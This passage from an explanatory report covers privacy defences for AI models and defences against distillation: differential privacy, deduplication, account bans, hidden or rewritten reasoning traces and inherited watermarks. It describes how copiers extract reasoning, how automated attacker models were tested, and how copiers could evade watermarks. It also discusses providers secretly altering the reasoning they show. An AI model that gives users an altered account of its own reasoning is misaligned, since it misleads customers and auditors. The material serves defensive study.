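| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | Almost all |

Real attacks usually do much worse than the formula allows, so a model with ε = 8 may be quite safe in practice, but the guarantee doesn't prove it.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a hospital stores each visit as a separate row, a guarantee of ε = 1 per record gives a patient with ten visits only ε = 10, which makes the factor e^ε about 22,000. Software mistakes can also break the guarantee, as they did in the two generators that read their ranges and categories from the real data.

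### What the noise costs

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters released in September 2025, shows how much less useful a model can be when it is trained privately from the beginning. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of 2 and covers sequences of 1,024 tokens. Google found no detectable memorisation when it gave the model 50 tokens of a training document and looked for the next 50. But Google judged the model to be about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored about 11%, compared with about 40% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size.

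Factual accuracy drops sharply because many facts appear only a few times in the training data, and the noise that hides one person's record also hides a rare fact. For the same reason, a private generator of hospital records will tend to leave out a disease that only five patients have. More data helps because it allows larger batches. If the noise stays the same and the batch becomes ten times as large, the noise in the average adjustment falls to a tenth. A company with billions of documents can use larger batches more easily than a registry with 1,000 patients, although the registry's patients probably need the protection more.

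Differential privacy does little to prevent property inference. Changing the share of men in a set of 40,000 photographs from 30% to 40% means changing 4,000 records, and at ε = 1 the guarantee then allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of up to e⁴⁰⁰⁰, which is no practical limit. Differential privacy doesn't restrict model extraction either, because someone copying a model wants its general behaviour, which private training is meant to preserve.

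### Removing duplicates

Deleting repeated items from the training data is much less demanding, and it can even save computing time because the model has less to process. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that a sequence occurring ten times in the training data appeared in language models' output about 1,000 times as often as one occurring once. Removing nine of the ten copies could therefore reduce the risk far more than tenfold.

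Deduplication helps less when a model passes over its data many times, because training then repeats every item anyway. Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 and trained a diffusion model on the rest. A search of about a million samples found copies of 986 training images, only 23% fewer than the 1,280 found before deduplication.

Deduplication programs also miss some repetition. A program that compares whole documents won't catch a string repeated within a single document, like the one GPT-2 memorised. A home address that appears on a hundred differently worded pages is also hard to catch. Removing duplicates doesn't protect an unusual item that occurs only once, such as the three pictures Nasr and colleagues recovered from Imagen. Deduplication is a sensible first step for almost any developer, but it can't guarantee that any particular person's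 data is protected.

### Filters that can reveal what they hide

Some owners of synthetic data generate more records than they need and delete any that are too close to a real one. This removes obvious copies but leaves signs of overfitting that don't depend on a synthetic record closely matching a real one.

The filter can also create a new leak. Suppose a generator would normally put about 40 of 100,000 samples in a small region around a patient's record. If the filter deletes all of them, the published table has a gap where the surrounding records suggest about 40 samples. The chance of such a gap arising by accident is about e⁻⁴⁰, so an attacker can infer that it surrounds a real record. The leak is less serious for a very unusual patient, because the generator might have put nothing near her anyway.

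If a chatbot service visibly blocks every answer that repeats training text, users can infer from a block that the text was in the training data.

A filter also undermines differential privacy. The guarantee covers anything computed from the protected model alone, but the filter uses the real records to decide what to delete, so the filtered table is no longer covered. Publishing similarity scores can be just as harmful. In *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, Ganev and De Cristofaro recovered 78% to 100% of the outliers in several training sets using only a generator and its similarity scores.

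### Account limits and coordinated traffic

The simplest defence against copying is to reduce how many outputs anyone can collect. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a student model's ability depends partly on how many outputs its developer gets. Per-account limits do little if one customer can open thousands of accounts, so providers try to identify accounts that act together. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* lists the main methods: classifiers to detect suspicious traffic, "fingerprints" of how accounts behave, and stricter checks on who opens accounts.

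OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts in a typical week and tries to remove whole networks of accounts at once, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began collecting outputs. These counts measure effort more than success, because providers don't know how many accounts they missed, and a rising count could mean either better detection or more copying.

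Anthropic also tries to discourage repeated attacks. It lowers usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract Claude's reasoning. Since 24 September 2026, it has also charged for requests that a safeguard blocks, as long as that safeguard wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests. Even at that rate, a business that sends 100,000 ordinary requests a day could have up to 100 of them blocked and would pay for them.

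Customers who fail an identity check, or who share a network with an attacker, may lose access. Toner told the Senate that companies have to weigh preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to use. Providers also have to turn away paying customers. According to 许, Anthropic has given up "meaningful revenue" on trillions of tokens, and it admits that doing nothing would be easier for a provider.

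Traffic detection works best against large, repetitive campaigns. It is much weaker against copiers who use relays, and useless against those who buy saved conversations. If one provider succeeds, copiers may move to another with weaker defences. Anthropic gives this as a reason for publishing its methods. OpenAI shares signs of attacks with other companies, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026).

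### Keeping the reasoning private

Providers hide a model's raw reasoning because student models learn more from it than from a summary. Anthropic trained one student model on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries. 许 reports that the first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and the second scored 71.8%.

Summaries removed more of the benefit when the student was better beforehand. A student that started at 60% still gained 11.8 of a possible 20.4 points from the summaries, while one that started at 70% gained only 1.8 of a possible 10.4.

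Several controls now protect the hidden reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the earlier conversation that the reasoning belongs to. Older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organisation that made the original request can reuse the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 5.5. A two-stage classifier screens for attempts to extract reasoning, and Anthropic puts its false alarm rate below 0.1%.

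OpenAI uses similar controls. O'Shei explains that the company's API drops the stored reasoning if someone changes an earlier message, and that classifiers check both a model's answers and the instructions it sends to outside tools.

When providers hide a model's reasoning, honest users lose a record of what it was doing. The blogger patrick (2026), in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, looked in his own session files for Claude's reasoning and found a 600-character signature with no readable text. He warns developers not to promise anyone an audit trail, since only customers with an enterprise agreement can get the full reasoning. O’Shei objects that users pay for the hidden tokens, and that reasoning is often the first sign that an automated job is going wrong. Someone who sees only a summary may notice too late to stop a destructive action. Hartman,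 Javaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, also cite evidence that summaries can invent steps or leave out important ones.

These are real costs, and the protection is only partial, since Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov's students still improved when they trained on artificial reasoning.

### What the providers' figures measure

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by "around 90 to 99%". Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure measures the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted.

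In November, OpenAI published different figures in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which measured how often attempts to extract a model's reasoning succeeded in the company's own tests. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) describes the main result as an average across those tests, and DoNews adds that six AI models acted as the attackers.

| Provider | What it measured | Before | After |
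|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasoning tokens extracted by distillers, with the earlier amount set at 100 | 100 | 1 to 10 |
| OpenAI | Success in extracting reasoning from earlier requests | 54.0% (GPT-6 Astra) | 0.2% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| OpenAI | Success in extracting reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Anthropic's figure is more relevant because it is about real campaigns, but it covers only the distillers Anthropic recognises. Suppose those distillers took 100 million reasoning tokens a month before the change and 5 million after it, a fall of 95%. If distillers Anthropic hadn't noticed took another 20 million a month both before and after, the total would have fallen from 120 million to 25 million, or by 79%.

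OpenAI's test doesn't have this problem, because OpenAI knows about every attack it runs. But six automated attackers may not try everything that a determined company would, and the test doesn't measure how much data anyone took from the public service.

Lowering an attack's success rate greatly hinders an attacker who needs many examples, even if some attempts still succeed. If each attempt could yield one piece of reasoning, collecting 1,000 pieces would take about 1,850 attempts at a 54% success rate and 500,000 at 0.2%. An attacker making 500,000 attempts would also be much easier to notice.

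Both companies measured only the theft of reasoning, so their results don't show a similar fall in the collection of ordinary answers, graded judgements or practice tasks. They also don't show how much worse the resulting student models became. The results are good evidence that the new controls protect reasoning, but they are far from showing that the controls have cut copying in general by 90%.

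### Answers that teach a student badly

A provider that wants to keep showing the reasoning can change it so that people can use it but a student learns little from it. In antidistillation sampling, the provider uses a stand-in for the student to estimate how much training on each possible next token would harm it. The program then chooses tokens by a combined score:

log p_teacher(v) + λ × harm(v)

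where v is a token and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives "so" 60% and "thus" 40%, and λ × harm is 0 for "so" and 1 for "thus". After rescaling, "so" falls to 36% and "thus" rises to 64%. Over thousands of tokens, many small changes like this can make the text much less useful for training.

Defences against distillation can also make a model's output worse for legitimate users. Hartman and colleagues give an example in which a model's response to a simple maths problem included the words "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber". Another method, DOGe, retrains the last layer of the teacher, the model being copied. The teacher's text then looks more natural but is still hard to follow, and the provider can't weaken the defence for trusted customers without more training.

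Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, leave the teacher alone and have a second language model rewrite its reasoning. The rewritten version must keep the correct answer and still make sense. To find a good instruction for the rewriter, they used a loop:

1. A language model proposes several rewriting instructions.
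2. The researchers train stand-in students on reasoning rewritten under each instruction.
3. They score each instruction by how much accuracy the students lose.
4. The language model sees the scores and proposes better instructions.

In the best results, students' accuracy fell by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or often rose. A drop that large was not typical. Stronger students lost more accuracy, apparently because they learned the faulty patterns better, which is encouraging for a provider worried about capable rivals.

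Hartman and colleagues object that most such methods need a stand-in student, and a provider doesn't know what model a rival will train. They also treat the problem as a game in which the provider moves first and the copier responds. If the copier can detect the altered text, they can filter it out or collect it differently. In a simplified version of the problem, adding noise of variance σ² to the scores of k tokens changes the text's distribution by at most

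k × σ² / 2

By this measure, changing 20 tokens in a 2,000-token explanation is up to a hundred times harder to detect than changing all of them.

TraceGuard disrupts only a few sentences in a model's reasoning. Earlier research had found that sentences about planning or doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", have an unusually large effect on where the reasoning goes, so TraceGuard finds them by looking for words that typically mark them. It needs no stand-in student model, and student models trained on the disrupted reasoning did worse than those trained on the original. However, the sentences about doubt are also what someone checking the model's work would most want to see.

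A student's developer can adapt even to changes they can't detect. Trace rewriting keeps the final answers correct, so the developer can discard the reasoning and use the answers. Ma and colleagues assume the student learns from a single teacher, but real developers often mix material from several, which would weaken the effect. Reinforcement learning might then undo some of the remaining damage. A defence that works against a student trained once on unfiltered text may therefore be much less effective against a large company.

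Altered outputs also raise a question of honesty, as Anthropic's undisclosed safeguards on Claude Fable 5 did. A provider that secretly altered the reasoning it shows to all customers would give them an inaccurate account of how the model reached its answer. If the provider altered the reasoning only for suspected copiers, it would still deceive customers it wrongly suspected.

### Watermarks that a student inherits

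A watermark can help a provider prove that someone copied its model, but it doesn't prevent the copying. Ordinary text watermarks are meant to show whether a model wrote a passage. To show distillation, the watermark has to survive training and appear in the student model's output.

In Ma and colleagues' version, the rewriter hides an association in the reasoning, so that a chosen trigger tends to lead to a chosen target. A student that trains on enough of this text learns the association. To test a suspected student, the provider sends it prompts that contain the trigger and checks whether it responds with the target. Ma and colleagues detected the mark with a few such prompts and essentially no false alarms.

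A low false alarm rate matters because an accused company will argue that its model behaved that way by chance. Suppose an innocent model would produce the target 1% of the time for each of five unrelated triggers. The chance that it would do so for all five is 0.01⁵, or one in 10 billion. Methods that rely on the overall frequency of certain words have more trouble avoiding false alarms, since two models trained on similar text may share some of those frequencies anyway.

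The rewriting does fairly little harm to honest users because it is meant to keep the answers correct, though these users still read slightly altered text. The larger weakness is that a copier may rewrite the text again before training, discard the reasoning, or add enough other material to weaken the mark. The provider also needs access to the suspected student model, which a company could prevent by using the model only internally.

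Even a clear result would show only that the student model learned from marked text. Its developer might have bought the text from a data vendor or found it in a public dataset, so the provider would need account records or other evidence to show who collected it.

### Samples already collected

These defences can't protect samples that have already left the provider's control. A hospital can withdraw an unsafe synthetic table and publish a differentially private one, but the privacy guarantee covers only the new table. Anyone who downloaded the old table can still attack it, and can use the two together if both came from the same patients.

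Samples can also become more revealing after release, because an attacker who learns nothing useful from a file today can keep it until someone publishes a better attack or a reference dataset from the same population. An owner deciding whether to release a dataset therefore has to consider future attacks as well as those covered by current tests.

Anthropic's stronger controls also can't undo the copying in the 16 million exchanges it reported in February, or in the much larger number it counted over the summer. Closing an account stops further requests, but the owner keeps the answers already saved and can sell them or train new student models on them. A watermark may still help identify those models, but only if the provider added it before sending the answers.
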